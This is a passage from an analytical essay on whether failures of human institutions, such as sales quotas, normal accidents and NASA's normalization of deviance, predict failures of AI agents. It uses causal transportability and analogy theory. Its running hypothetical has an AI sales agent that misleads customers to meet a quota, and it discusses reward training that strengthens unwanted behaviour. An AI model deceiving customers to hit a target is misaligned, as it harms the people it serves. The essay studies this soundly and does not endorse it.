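A company now wants to replace its staff with an AI agent and put the same quota in the agent's instructions. Suppose the agent has no counterpart of fear, and the quota otherwise affects it as it affects a salesperson who is not afraid. The difference node then points only at Z. We keep the rates from the firms but change the shares to 0 for the first row and 1 for the second, which gives 0 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.10 = 0.10. The company should expect the agent to mislead about one customer in ten, rather than one in four.

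The calculation also works for intermediate cases. If a threat to replace the agent with another model produced something with the same effect as fear in a quarter of conversations, the rate would be 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.15. But these rates include mis-selling that would happen without a quota, so they overstate the quota's effect. If staff with neither a quota nor fear mislead 4% of customers, and the agent would do the same, then the quota adds 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06 to the rate for an agent without fear.

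The figure of 0.10 depends on three conditions. One is that no difference between AI agents and salespeople affects mis-selling directly. This means a fearless AI agent must respond to a quota as a fearless salesperson does, which is a large assumption that we discuss later.

Another assumption is that fear and mis-selling have no unmeasured common cause. Suppose that the fearless fifth of the staff are the best at selling, so they neither worry about the quota nor need to mislead anyone to meet it. In an extreme case, fear might have no effect, and skill would account for the whole gap between 0.30 and 0.10. The table would look the same, but an agent with no fear and the same mix of skill as the whole staff would mislead 26% of customers, not 10%. Pearl and Bareinboim's condition for using a variable such as fear is that, once we know whether there is a quota and whether the seller is afraid,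 the chance of mis-selling must not depend on which population the seller comes from. Differences in skill could violate this condition, because a fearless salesperson is probably skilled and a fearless AI agent may not be.

The last condition is that some of the firms' salespeople with quotas are unafraid. If all of them were afraid, nobody could fill in the second row of the table, which is the only row that applies to the AI agent. Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues (2019), in *Variable selection for transportability*, call this requirement transport-positivity, which means that every relevant combination of characteristics found in the target must also occur in the source among people who received the treatment. A researcher without such data could measure degrees of fear and extrapolate the trend to zero, but the result would depend on the assumed shape of the trend. This problem may be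 common with institutional analogies, since firms have never employed anyone who lacks all concern for pay, reputation and career.

Dealing with such problems by adjusting for as many differences between people and machines as possible could make an estimate less precise. Mehrotra and colleagues tested a similar strategy on simulated data, with an effect of 70 in the source and 40 in the target. Their estimates were right on average whenever they adjusted for the variable that made the effects differ. Precision fell when they also adjusted for variables that differed between the populations but had no influence on the outcome, and rose when they adjusted for other causes of the outcome. They recommend starting from the causes of the outcome in the source rather than from the most obvious differences. Their simulations left out variables that the treatment itself affects, such as fear in this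 case. Adjusting for those variables requires more measurements and stronger assumptions.

### When a difference acts on the outcome

The agent's rate of mis-selling under a quota might be 0.01 if its developers trained it never to deceive customers, or 0.40 if they rewarded it in training for persuading people. Either way, the agent responds to the quota differently from a fearless salesperson, so a difference node points at mis-selling itself. In the derivation, s no longer drops out of P(y | do(x), z, s). That term describes an experiment on the AI agent, and the firms' figures are compatible with any value for it between 0 and 1.

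Observing the target does not always help either. Bareinboim and Pearl prove this with a small example in which a hidden coin toss decides whether people take a treatment when nobody intervenes. In the source, the outcome occurs exactly when someone's treatment does not match the coin. People left alone always match the coin, so observers never see the outcome, while experimenters who force the treatment on everyone see it half the time. In the target, either the outcome occurs exactly when the treatment matches the coin, or it always occurs. Observers there would see the outcome every time under both possibilities. But if someone forced the treatment on everyone, the outcome would occur half the time under the first possibility and every time under the second. Because the available data are the same under both, no formula can calculate the treatment's effect in the target from them.

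The problem is easier if no hidden factor affects both treatment and outcome. If companies gave quotas to some of their AI agents and not to others, for reasons unrelated to mis-selling, we could estimate the effect of quotas by comparing the two groups. Pearl and Bareinboim call such an effect trivially transportable, because estimating it requires no evidence from human institutions.

Differences in who gets the treatment, by contrast, don't prevent an experimental finding from carrying over. Managers and AI developers may set quotas for quite different reasons, but an experiment assigns the quotas at random, so those reasons don't affect its result.

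All of this assumes that a single causal graph describes both populations. The functions can differ to any degree, but each variable must have the same possible causes in both populations. Bareinboim and Pearl explain that researchers can loosen this assumption by starting from the target's graph, though they would need to know that graph. Pearl and Bareinboim leave some cases for a more elaborate method, including those where an arrow points in opposite directions in the two populations.

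The assumption is reasonable for two cities full of people, but it is the most doubtful one for a firm and a language model. The worked example treated fear as a variable that salespeople and AI agents both have, with a value that is always zero in the agents. This works mathematically for variables that the agent lacks, but the agent may also have variables that salespeople lack. For instance, it learned from a great deal of text about pushy salesmen, and a quota in its instructions might lead it to write as they do. A graph drawn from a study of firms does not include that path. If we suspect that the path exists, we have to put a difference node on mis-selling, because the agent's route from quota to mis-selling may differ, and that node blocks the transfer.

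Even variables that appear in both cases may not be the same thing. A salesperson's quota is a standing condition of employment tied to pay, whereas the agent's quota is a sentence in its instructions.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ: how common a variable is, how strongly it acts, and whether it acts at all. Economists usually adjust only for how common it is. In Khosrowi's example, extra tuition might make schooling more effective in one place by helping pupils review their lessons, and less effective in another where classmates look down on those who need it. If we counted the pupils with extra tuition in the second place and applied the benefit measured in the first, our prediction would move in the wrong direction. In our calculation for the AI agent, we likewise adjusted only for how common fear is and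 assumed that nothing else differed.

### The extrapolator's circle

The obvious way to establish that a fearless AI agent responds to a quota as a fearless salesperson does is to give some AI agents a quota and count the customers they mislead. But that count answers the original question directly, so the evidence from firms is no longer needed.

Philosophers call this problem the extrapolator's circle. Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks raised it in the 1990s about animal experiments. It seems we can't know that rats are a good guide to how a drug affects people unless we already know how the drug affects people. A successful method has to justify applying the finding to the target using partial knowledge of the target that wouldn't give the answer by itself.

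Khosrowi argues that the economists' adjustments fall into the circle. Suppose smaller classes improve pupils' results, especially where the teachers are better. If the improvement equals b + g × (teacher quality), we can predict it in a new town by measuring teacher quality there, but only if b and g have the same values in that town. One way to check g is to run an experiment there that varies both class size and teacher quality. That experiment would measure the effect of smaller classes directly, making the original study redundant.

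The circle is often a matter of degree. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, renames it the "extrapolator's bind" and asks how much the evidence from the source still contributes, either by changing the conclusion or by making us more confident in it. In the sales example, the evidence from the firms matters a great deal at first, because the prediction for the AI agent would double if fearless staff misled 20% of customers instead of 10%. After a trial of the agent with a thousand simulated customers, the firms' figure would hardly matter.

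The same question applies to any institutional analogy. If a writer would expect the same of AI even if companies had always behaved impeccably, the institution only illustrates the claim and isn't evidence for it.

### Comparative process tracing

The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a way out of the circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. In his method, comparative process tracing, the researcher first learns the whole mechanism in the source. The researcher then compares source and target only at the stages where they are most likely to differ, preferably at a late stage through which every effect must pass. *Models and mechanisms*, which presents the method for animal experiments, requires any such account to explain both how a transfer can be justified despite relevant differences and how anyone can recognise a suitable animal with only limited information about people.

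Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison that moulds produce on food. Experiments had shown that it causes cancer in several animal species, though the strength of the effect varied with how each species breaks the poison down. People who had eaten it had high rates of liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a leading cause of the same cancer, so it was unclear whether the poison was the cause.

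As Khosrowi retells the case, the mechanism in animals runs from exposure through five intermediate stages to cancer. Suppose that animals and people are most likely to differ at the third and fifth stages, and that the poison can cause cancer only through the fifth. Then the fifth stage is a bottleneck, and researchers need to compare animals and people only there. If exposure produces the same change at that stage in both, any earlier differences have not stopped the effect. Researchers could investigate parts of the human mechanism in cell cultures, without exposing anyone to the poison.

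Even when the method succeeds, it usually supports only a modest conclusion. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo 2009), a review of Steel's book, explains the underlying theorem. Suppose a substance promotes cancer in rats, and none of the pathways in rats works against the others. Then the substance promotes cancer in people as long as the mechanism is intact in at least some of them. We cannot infer from this how many people will fall ill. In our example, the method might support the claim that quotas cause some AI agents to mislead some customers, but not the figure of 0.10.

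Russo adds that different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities, so we can learn that a cause operates in the target without learning how. A remedy that works in an institution may therefore fail in an AI system, even if the same cause operates in both. For example, job security might help when staff mislead customers because they fear losing their jobs, but it won't help when an AI agent misleads customers because it imitates the salesmen in its training text.

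In *Extrapolation of Experimental Results through Analogical Reasoning from Latent Classes* (2019), Van Eersel, Koppenol-Gonzalez and Reiss doubt that the method suits the human sciences. Experiments on people often show that one thing causes another without showing how, and several mechanisms may be plausible. The same mechanism can also have opposite effects in different settings. In addition, many of the variables can't be observed directly. An economist can count misleading sales, for example, but has to infer fear from questionnaires or behaviour.

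A useful bottleneck is also hard to find in an AI agent. The agent affects customers only through the messages it sends, but checking whether a quota makes those messages misleading already measures mis-selling. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a researcher could look there instead. But the written reasoning is a bottleneck only if the agent has to write down its intention to mislead a customer before it can do so, and nothing guarantees this.

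### Explaining harm and predicting it

Khosrowi's main objection concerns the kind of question that comparative process tracing can answer. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and already had cancer, and researchers wanted to know whether one had caused the other. He calls this *attributive* extrapolation. In *predictive* extrapolation, by contrast, nobody in the target has yet received the treatment, and the question is what will happen when they do. (Julian Reiss, one of the three critics just mentioned, has questioned whether the researchers escaped the circle even with aflatoxin.)

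Khosrowi illustrates the difficulty with mosquito nets. Suppose free nets have reduced malaria in one region. The nets work only if people hang them properly, and in some places people have used them for fishing. In a region that has never had free nets, nobody has hung or misused one, so the region's statistics include no data on this mechanism. Researchers could hand out some nets and observe how people use them, but they hoped to predict the effect without running that experiment.

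Claims about future AI systems are mostly predictive. Nobody has given an AI system the power of a government, so there are no records to check for the mechanism that corrupts or restrains governments. An example of an attributive question is why a deployed sales agent has been misleading customers. The history of sales quotas could help answer it by suggesting a possible cause, and investigators could then look for evidence of that cause in the agent's records.

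For predictive cases, Khosrowi recommends evidence that economists tend to neglect. Researchers can test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask people what they would do with a free net. People may be overconfident or have reasons to mislead, so it helps to compare several sources and to ask people about their neighbours as well as themselves. Their answers may reveal a serious difference between two regions without revealing the size of the effect, so researchers still need the original study. The equivalent for AI would be to ask a model how it would behave under a quota. The answer would have the same weaknesses, and if the model already exists, there is less reason to rely on its answer because researchers can impose the quota and observe how it behaves.

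The philosopher Francesco Guala thinks that extrapolation may not always require tracing a process. In *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2010), he regards Steel's method as the best analysis so far, but close in spirit to older accounts based on analogy, including his own. Russo reports that Steel has accepted that his method is a form of analogical reasoning. In his book, however, Steel objected that Guala did not specify clearly enough where to compare the mechanisms, and so did not escape the extrapolator's circle.

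Guala's best-known example concerns auctions of drilling rights off the American coast, in which companies seemed to pay too much. When nobody knows what a tract is worth, the highest bidder is likely to be the one who has overestimated it most, a problem economists call the winner's curse. If this was the explanation, public information about a tract should lead to more cautious bids. As van Eersel and colleagues recount, John Kagel and Dan Levin found that bids in a laboratory experiment fell when participants received public information. They then turned to records of real leases, which showed that companies made higher profits on tracts about which they had more public information. Because the same variation went with the same result in both settings, it was reasonable to think that the same thing was happening in both, although similar results can have different causes.

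The drilling auctions were also attributive, since the overpayment had already happened. A more encouraging case for prediction is the American government's sale of broadcasting licences, which Russo mentions. Economists tested several sets of auction rules in the laboratory, the government adopted one of them in 1994, and the sale went as they expected. It probably helped that the government could make the real auction's rules match the tested ones. Toxicologists have no such control over the human liver, but AI developers have some over their agents, since they decide the agents' roles, instructions and incentives. They have much less control over how a model responds to these.

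Van Eersel and colleagues suggest refining Guala's approach by looking for groups within the source that respond differently, then asking which group the target resembles. They describe a study of memory in 210 children. When the researchers grouped the children by age, no group seemed to rely particularly on words or on images. When a statistical method grouped them by their pattern of answers instead, it found five groups that did differ, and membership had little to do with age. Averages for whole institutions may hide similar differences. The prediction for our AI sales agent came entirely from the fearless fifth of the staff, and a researcher could not have made it from the overall average of 0.26 alone.

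### How far experiments on AI systems loosen the circle

For Khosrowi, intervening in the target falls trivially into the circle, because the experiment measures the effect there directly. Having to experiment on the target is a serious problem in development economics, where an experiment may take years and can harm the people it was supposed to help. The problem is much smaller with an existing AI model. A developer can run thousands of conversations with simulated customers, put the quota in a random half of them, and compare the results within days. The copies of the model are identical at the start and carry nothing over from one conversation to the next unless the developer arranges it.

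When a simulation can answer a question about an existing model, running it is usually better than trying to escape the circle. Researchers can still use the institution to decide what to test, as those who compared teams of AI agents with single agents did. But if an experiment on the AI system contradicts an analogy with a firm, the experimental result should normally take precedence.

Experiments can also test one link of a causal chain when testing the whole chain would be slow or dangerous. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that if researchers can run a second experiment in the target to measure how the treatment affects the intermediate variable, they can calculate the treatment's overall effect there under weaker assumptions. Suppose a bank wants to know whether an AI agent with a quota would leave its customers in debt ten years later. It can measure in a simulation how often the quota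 leads the agent to mislead people, and use its records of human sales staff to estimate how often misleading sales lead to debt. Borrowing this second link from the human records is much safer than borrowing the behaviour of the staff, because the link depends mainly on customers, who are human in both cases. The bank would still have to check that the agent misleads people about the same kinds of product, and that customers trust it as much as they trusted human staff.

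Pearl calls the general version of this idea meta-synthesis. A researcher breaks the effect to be estimated into parts and takes each part from a study that shares the relevant mechanism with the target, rather than averaging studies of different populations. This can sometimes produce an estimate even when no single study would be enough.

But each part needs at least one suitable source, and for the most worrying predictions about AI, one part may have none. An example is how a highly capable AI system would behave with the power of a large government. Researchers can test present models, but nobody has given one that much power, and simulated power may not have the same effect, particularly if the model recognises the simulation. Governments have had that power, but the people who run them differ from AI systems in ways that may directly affect how they use it. On a selection diagram,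 both sources would have a difference node pointing at the outcome. A future system may also differ from present models in its training and abilities, so even after a perfect experiment on a present model, researchers would still have to justify applying the result to the future system.

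## Why an institution and an AI system might share a failure

To apply a finding about firms to an AI system, we need a reason to think the same mechanism operates in both, and there are four main candidates. A mathematical result may apply to both. A similar process, such as market competition or training by reward, may have shaped both. The AI system may have learned institutional habits from human-written text. Or the AI system may be part of a human institution, in which case a theory of institutions covers it without any analogy. These reasons support different conclusions, including different predictions about future systems.

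### A mathematical result that covers both

If every member of a group has to talk to every other member, a group of n members has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that must communicate, which is 45 pairs for 10 members and 4,950 for 100. The formula applies to both civil servants and AI agents. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, list growing communication as one reason firms become less efficient as they expand. They see a similar trade-off for AI agents, where the gain from adding specialists has to outweigh the extra coordination failures.

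The result holds only if every member communicates directly with every other. If 100 members communicate only through one member of the group, they need 99 channels rather than 4,950. The formula also counts pairs without measuring how long each conversation takes, so it does not show that a large team of agents will be as slow as a large ministry.

When a theorem applies to an AI system, the institution adds no evidence, just as the Earth added none to Galileo's argument about the moon. The institution's history can still show how often real groups satisfy the theorem's premises. The best-known candidate for a result that applies to both is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become less reliable once it is a target. The law has several mathematical versions. A theorem's conclusion also applies to future AI systems, however developers train them, as long as the premises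 remain true of them.

### Competition and training

In Stross's account, competition leaves only companies that put money first. Training by reward seems similar, because both processes preserve whatever scores well, regardless of why.

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, develops the comparison with biology. A firm's routines, meaning its standard ways of working, store knowledge much as genes do, and selection acts on them. Harré describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to divide a change in a population into parts. In a simplified form:

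w̄ × Δπ̄ = Cov(w, π) + (changes within firms)

π is some trait of a firm, w is the firm's growth, and a bar marks an average. The covariance, Cov(w, π), is positive if firms with more of the trait grow faster. For example, suppose three invented firms of equal size mislead 0%, 10% and 20% of their customers. Over a year the first shrinks to 0.8 of its size, the second stays the same and the third grows to 1.2 times its size. The average share of customers misled rises from 10% to (0.8 × 0 + 1 × 10 + 1.2 × 20)/3, or about 11.3%. No firm has changed its behaviour, so the covariance accounts for the whole increase.

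Harré likes the equation's generality, because it assumes nothing about causes. That also means it can't show that two systems will share a failure. It would give the same 11.3% whether misleading customers made firms grow or the least honest firm happened to be in a booming city. It also can't show whether an AI model would earn more reward by deceiving people.

It is also doubtful how far firms evolve by selection. Natural selection requires individuals that differ, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer descendants because of them. Firms differ and some fail, but a successful firm seldom produces new firms. Instead, it grows, it buys its rivals, or they copy it. Harré acknowledges that knowledge passes between organisations as well as down the generations, and that routines operate within rules that people designed. If managers change routines on purpose, much of the change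 happens within firms, and the failure of other firms explains little of it. A harmful routine can also survive for decades in a firm that makes its money from other activities.

Training a language model also differs from a market in that it repeatedly adjusts a single model instead of keeping the best of many competing ones. It is more like a manager who revises every routine after every sale. Because training adjusts a low-scoring model instead of eliminating it, the comparison with markets gives no reason to think that training produces a drive to survive.

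A process that rewards a measured result tends to strengthen whatever produces that result, including behaviour nobody wanted, whether that process is a market or a model's training. Training may do this more thoroughly than a market, because it can link a score to a single answer, whereas a firm's annual profit depends on thousands of decisions. But to predict the failure, we have to know what the process rewarded, because a firm that depends on sales and a model trained on users' ratings may go wrong in quite different ways.

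### Habits learned from human text

A language model may learn a human failing from its training text even if it lacks what causes that failing in people. Xian and colleagues point out that models have neither the human experience nor the evolutionary history behind people's social behaviour.

Studies that use models in place of human subjects give some idea of how much models inherit from people. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) describes encouraging results from simple settings. Models have shown fairness and reciprocity in classic games, and Cui and colleagues used models to replicate about 75% of 156 experiments from psychology and management. It is less clear how well models imitate people when each person's best choice depends on what others do, as it usually does in an institution.

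*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested this with twelve small models in 9,115 runs of several games. In the public goods game, four players each receive 20 points a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool returns 0.4 points to every player, so the group gains but the contributor loses. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better in any single round by defecting. In the naming game, 24 players meet in random pairs and try to choose the same name from a list of ten.

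| Game | People in earlier experiments | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods, first round | Contribute about half their points | 8 of 11 matched people to within 10 percentage points |
| Public goods, last round | Contribute about 15% | None of 11 matched; 7 gave more than at the start |
| Public goods with fines | Contribute more when players can fine each other | Final contributions fell in 4 of 9 |
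| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate in 20–50% of rounds on average | None of 12 fell in this range |
| Naming game | Always settle on a shared name | 10 of 12 usually did |

The models often started as people do and then behaved differently. The result about fines matters most for institutional analogies. In four of these models, letting agents fine each other did not improve cooperation, although someone reasoning from human experiments would have expected it to. In one of the four, fines cut final contributions by 53 percentage points.

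Average cooperation in the dilemma also ranged from 0% to 100% across the models. Bin Tareaf cautions that the models were all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results don't establish how the most capable models behave. The human figures come mainly from university students in Europe, North America and Israel.

In one of the experiments, a model showed a human habit without the reason people have for it. People often defect in the last round of a repeated dilemma because they no longer need the other player's goodwill. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating paid more in every round, including the last. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but still defected in 32% of final rounds.

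### Telling inheritance from shared structure

If an AI sales agent with a quota misleads customers, it may be copying the salespeople in its training text, or it may have found an effective way to meet the quota. Researchers can change the training text and the quota one at a time and see whether the agent still misleads customers.

| Change | If the agent is copying salespeople | If the agent is responding to the quota |
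|---|---|---|
| Describe the same task without the language of sales | Misleads less | Misleads as much |
| Keep the wording, but stop misleading sales from counting towards the quota | Still misleads | Stops |
| Call the agent a librarian, with the same quota | Misleads less | Misleads as much |
| Train it without text about pushy salespeople | Misleads less | Misleads as much |

Real results are rarely this clear, and both explanations may be partly right. Trivial changes in wording can also alter a model's behaviour. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of two actions, one model's rate of cooperation fell by 58 percentage points. Researchers therefore need to try several wordings before they conclude that a failure depends on the language of sales.

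Researchers can easily miss the change that matters, as happened in the naming game. Six models settled on a name as early as the experiment could detect, and the five with complete records had agreed from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf initially concluded that they were retrieving a convention instead of forming one. But every agent had seen the names in the same order. When each agent got its own order, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50, and still settled on the same name. They shared a preference for that name but also had to negotiate, which the identical lists had hidden.

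A model may also fail to respond to incentives without following any human habit. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that rejecting an offer earned 40 points, which made it better to reject any offer below 40. One model still accepted every offer, even 10 points. People usually reject very low offers, so the model wasn't following a human habit. Researchers who looked only at whether behaviour changed with the payoffs would mistake this for an inherited human habit.

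Qwen3-32B's results are harder to interpret. Under the new rules it rejected offers up to 30 points but accepted offers of 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf sees this as a memorised human boundary, because people tend to reject offers below about a third of the total. But the model showed no such boundary under the ordinary rules, where memorised results from human experiments ought to be most useful. Its defection in the last round of the dilemma is better evidence of inheritance.

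Changing a model's role may have no effect only because the model plays the new role badly. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes earlier work that gave several models the same descriptions of people. Economists should be less affected than laypeople by how a choice is phrased, but only one of the models reproduced this difference. Some roles also add a new goal. Instructions to be self-interested eliminated cooperation in two of Bin Tareaf's models, which might have been imitating selfish people or simply following the instructions.

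The most direct test is to train two otherwise identical models, one without the relevant text, and give both the same quota. This is expensive for a large model, and a habit that appears in millions of ordinary documents is hard to filter out.

The difference between the two explanations matters most for systems that learn less from human text and more from reward. A failure inherited from human text should fade in these systems, though it may survive for a while if developers train them on text written by older models with the same habit. A failure that comes from the incentive should persist as long as the incentive does, and may get worse as systems get better at earning reward. Inherited good habits can fade too. If a model is honest with customers only because it imitates conscientious professionals, its honesty is weak evidence that a successor that learned mainly from reward will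 also be honest.

There is weak evidence of such a shift in the ultimatum game, from one small model. It was the only one of the twelve models that rejected offers below 40 points and accepted the rest almost without exception, and the only one trained to reason. In the dilemma, it behaved no more like people than similar models did.

### AI inside a human organisation

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, observes that human organisations deploy all AI systems, and argues that in high-risk uses the people and the AI must work together as a reliable organisation. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, define an "AI system" broadly enough to include staff, incentives and approval procedures as well as the model. Under this definition, research on industrial disasters applies directly to AI systems, but we can learn much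 less from it about what the model would do by itself than about how the whole organisation may fail.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed one of the best-known theories of such failures after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and contradictory instrument readings prevented the operators from understanding what was happening. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow blamed two properties of the system. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't immediately understand. *Tight coupling* means that a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving little time to respond. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the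 system, even if they are rare.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, apply this theory to AI and find that AI systems are already highly complex. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that anyone applying the theory to a particular deployment has to identify the interactions involved.

A lapse at Anthropic shows what that requires. The company runs filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on any of the traffic through its platforms for collecting human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which takes its figures from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). According to Darth Sahara (2026),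 in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, an article on the Russian site iXBT, a setting meant only for internal use switched off both blocking and logging. The lapse therefore removed records that might have revealed it, which is a good example of interactive complexity. But the fault lasted eleven months without setting off a rapid chain of failures, so the system doesn't look tightly coupled. Perrow's theory therefore helps to explain why nobody noticed the lapse, but his prediction that accidents are unavoidable doesn't follow.

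The main criticism of Perrow is that he was too pessimistic. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree that complexity and coupling increase risk, and that backup devices can make matters worse. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. But Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, when engineers can also remove hazards, simplify a design or separate its parts. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. At Anthropic, separate controls for blocking and logging would have been a remedy of this kind. Hopkins is harsher, arguing in *The limits of normal accident theory*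 that the theory covers very few accidents, defines its concepts poorly and is wrong in some crucial respects.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation of disaster in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed. Engineers had objected to the launch the night before because of the cold. A presidential commission described managers under pressure who broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. Vaughan initially accepted this account and chose the case as an example of misconduct. Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster* that, in the thirteenth month of her research, she discovered that the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules. Even the "waivers" that had angered the commission were formal documents recording an extra review. She abandoned her hypothesis and reconstructed almost a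 decade of decisions from an archive of more than 122,000 pages.

She found that engineers and managers had repeatedly treated damage to the O-rings as a warning, analysed it, and classified it as an acceptable risk. Each successful flight then became a precedent for the next. Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance* and explained it by three conditions:

- **Production of culture:** Repeated decisions to fly created a shared belief that the damage was acceptable.
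- **Culture of production:** Engineers and managers had both learned to see compromises between safety, cost and schedule as a normal part of the job.
- **Structural secrecy:** The organisation's structure hid the seriousness of the problem. Thick packages of charts and day-long arguments shrank to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top review.

Vaughan later found a similar slide behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia, where NASA had grown used to foam breaking off the fuel tank.

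People who apply this idea to AI sometimes miss its most surprising part, which is that an organization can relax its standards while following its own protocols. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) describes deviance as "ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing their standards". NASA did relax its standards, but by following its protocols, and stricter obedience to them would not have saved Challenger.

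In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply this point from Vaughan's work to the companies that build AI, arguing that a developer can complete every safety test and still drift towards disaster. Competition discourages caution, companies treat uneventful releases as evidence that the next model is safe, and safety staff may have little influence over release decisions. The companies also write and enforce many of their own safety policies. Barkett and colleagues compare this to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, where Boeing employees did much of the work that the regulator was supposed to oversee.

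They concede that this evidence is consistent with normalization but doesn't prove it, since a company that loosens a safety policy may have learned that the old one was needlessly strict. They propose to test this by comparing successive versions of each policy with events at the time. Changes should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, and competitors' moves if companies are normalizing deviance. Their historical cases also can't show how often such conditions lead to disaster, because all three organisations they chose had a disaster.

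Vaughan's theory can be applied to an AI company without assuming that machines behave like people, but the company must still resemble NASA in the relevant ways. NASA's engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure the damage, while an AI developer may struggle to tell a worrying anomaly from a model's ordinary behaviour. The theory will also apply less directly as AI agents take over reviewing, because Vaughan's explanation depends partly on engineers' professional training and loyalty to their employers. An AI reviewer might call a risk acceptable just as readily because it has read so many reports that do, but the claim that it inherited this habit from those reports would need to be tested.

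## How far an analogy should move a belief

Vaughan's history of NASA is a good reason to test whether AI reviewers call risks acceptable out of habit, but it may not be a reason to expect that they do. If the chance is only 2%, but a test takes an afternoon and an undetected failure would do serious damage, the hypothesis is worth testing even though it is probably false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of "plausible." A plausible hypothesis can be one that has passed an initial screening and merits investigation, which is not a matter of degree, or one that has some degree of probability. Bartha's procedure tests for plausibility only in the first sense.

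Bartha (2022), in *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, distinguishes three grades of support. At the lowest grade, an analogy shows only that a hypothesis is probable enough to take seriously. For example, in 1971 the archaeologist Christopher Donnan learned that potters in Peru mark their pots to show who owns them when several people share a kiln. Ancient Moche pots have similar marks on their necks, and Donnan suggested that these marks served the same purpose, but he claimed only that this was a possible explanation for others to test.

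At the middle grade, new evidence from the source raises the probability of the conclusion. Researchers use mice to study spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that kills the nerve cells that control the muscles. Mice never get the disease naturally, so researchers have to engineer mice that do. Mice also lack a backup gene that people have. A treatment that works in the engineered mice is still some evidence that it will work in people.

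At the highest grade, the analogy makes the conclusion very probable. The nineteenth-century engineer William Froude predicted the resistance of full-sized ships from small models. He found that the important quantity was v/√(gl), where v is speed, l is hull length and g is the strength of gravity. If a model and a ship have the same value of this quantity, their resistance from waves and eddies is proportional to the cube of their length. So if a 5-metre model meets 10 newtons of this resistance, a 100-metre ship at the matching speed will meet 20³ × 10, or 80,000 newtons.

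Froude could be so precise because he had a well-tested law that covered both the model and the ship. Nobody has such a law for companies and AI systems, apart from simple results such as the number of pairs in a group. Most institutional analogies are therefore closer to Donnan's argument than to Froude's.

### Evidence that everybody already has

Bayesians treat a person's confidence in a hypothesis as a probability, and evidence supports the hypothesis if learning it raises that probability. How much it should rise depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. For example, someone who thinks a hypothesis is 20% likely gives it odds of 1 to 4. If they then learn something three times as probable under the hypothesis as under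 its negation, the odds become 3 to 4, which is a probability of about 43%.

This is a problem for institutional analogies because readers already know most of the facts in them. Someone who has known for years that fossil fuel companies denied climate change learns nothing when a writer on AI mentions it. For that reader, the fact has probability 1 whether or not AI is dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is also 1. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen added that people who follow a rule for raising their confidence without new evidence will accept as fair a set of bets that is certain to lose them money.

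There are at least three solutions. One is to let the analogy help set the prior probability, the probability before any testing. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought analogies were among the most important ways to show that a new hypothesis is serious enough to deserve a prior well above zero. This works only once for each hypothesis, so someone who has already used the record of corporations to set their prior shouldn't raise it again whenever they read another essay about corporations.

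The second is to let people revise their priors informally when an analogy makes them see the importance of something they already knew, as archaeologists do when they reinterpret old finds. This approach is realistic, since nobody works out every consequence of what they know, but it has no rules for how large the revision should be. After reading the same essay on corporations, one person might revise a prior by 1 percentage point and another by 40, and we can't use Bayesian theory to determine which of them overreacted.

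The third is to collect new evidence from the source, as the medical researchers do with mice. The best-developed version of this idea comes from black hole physics.

### Black holes and dumb holes

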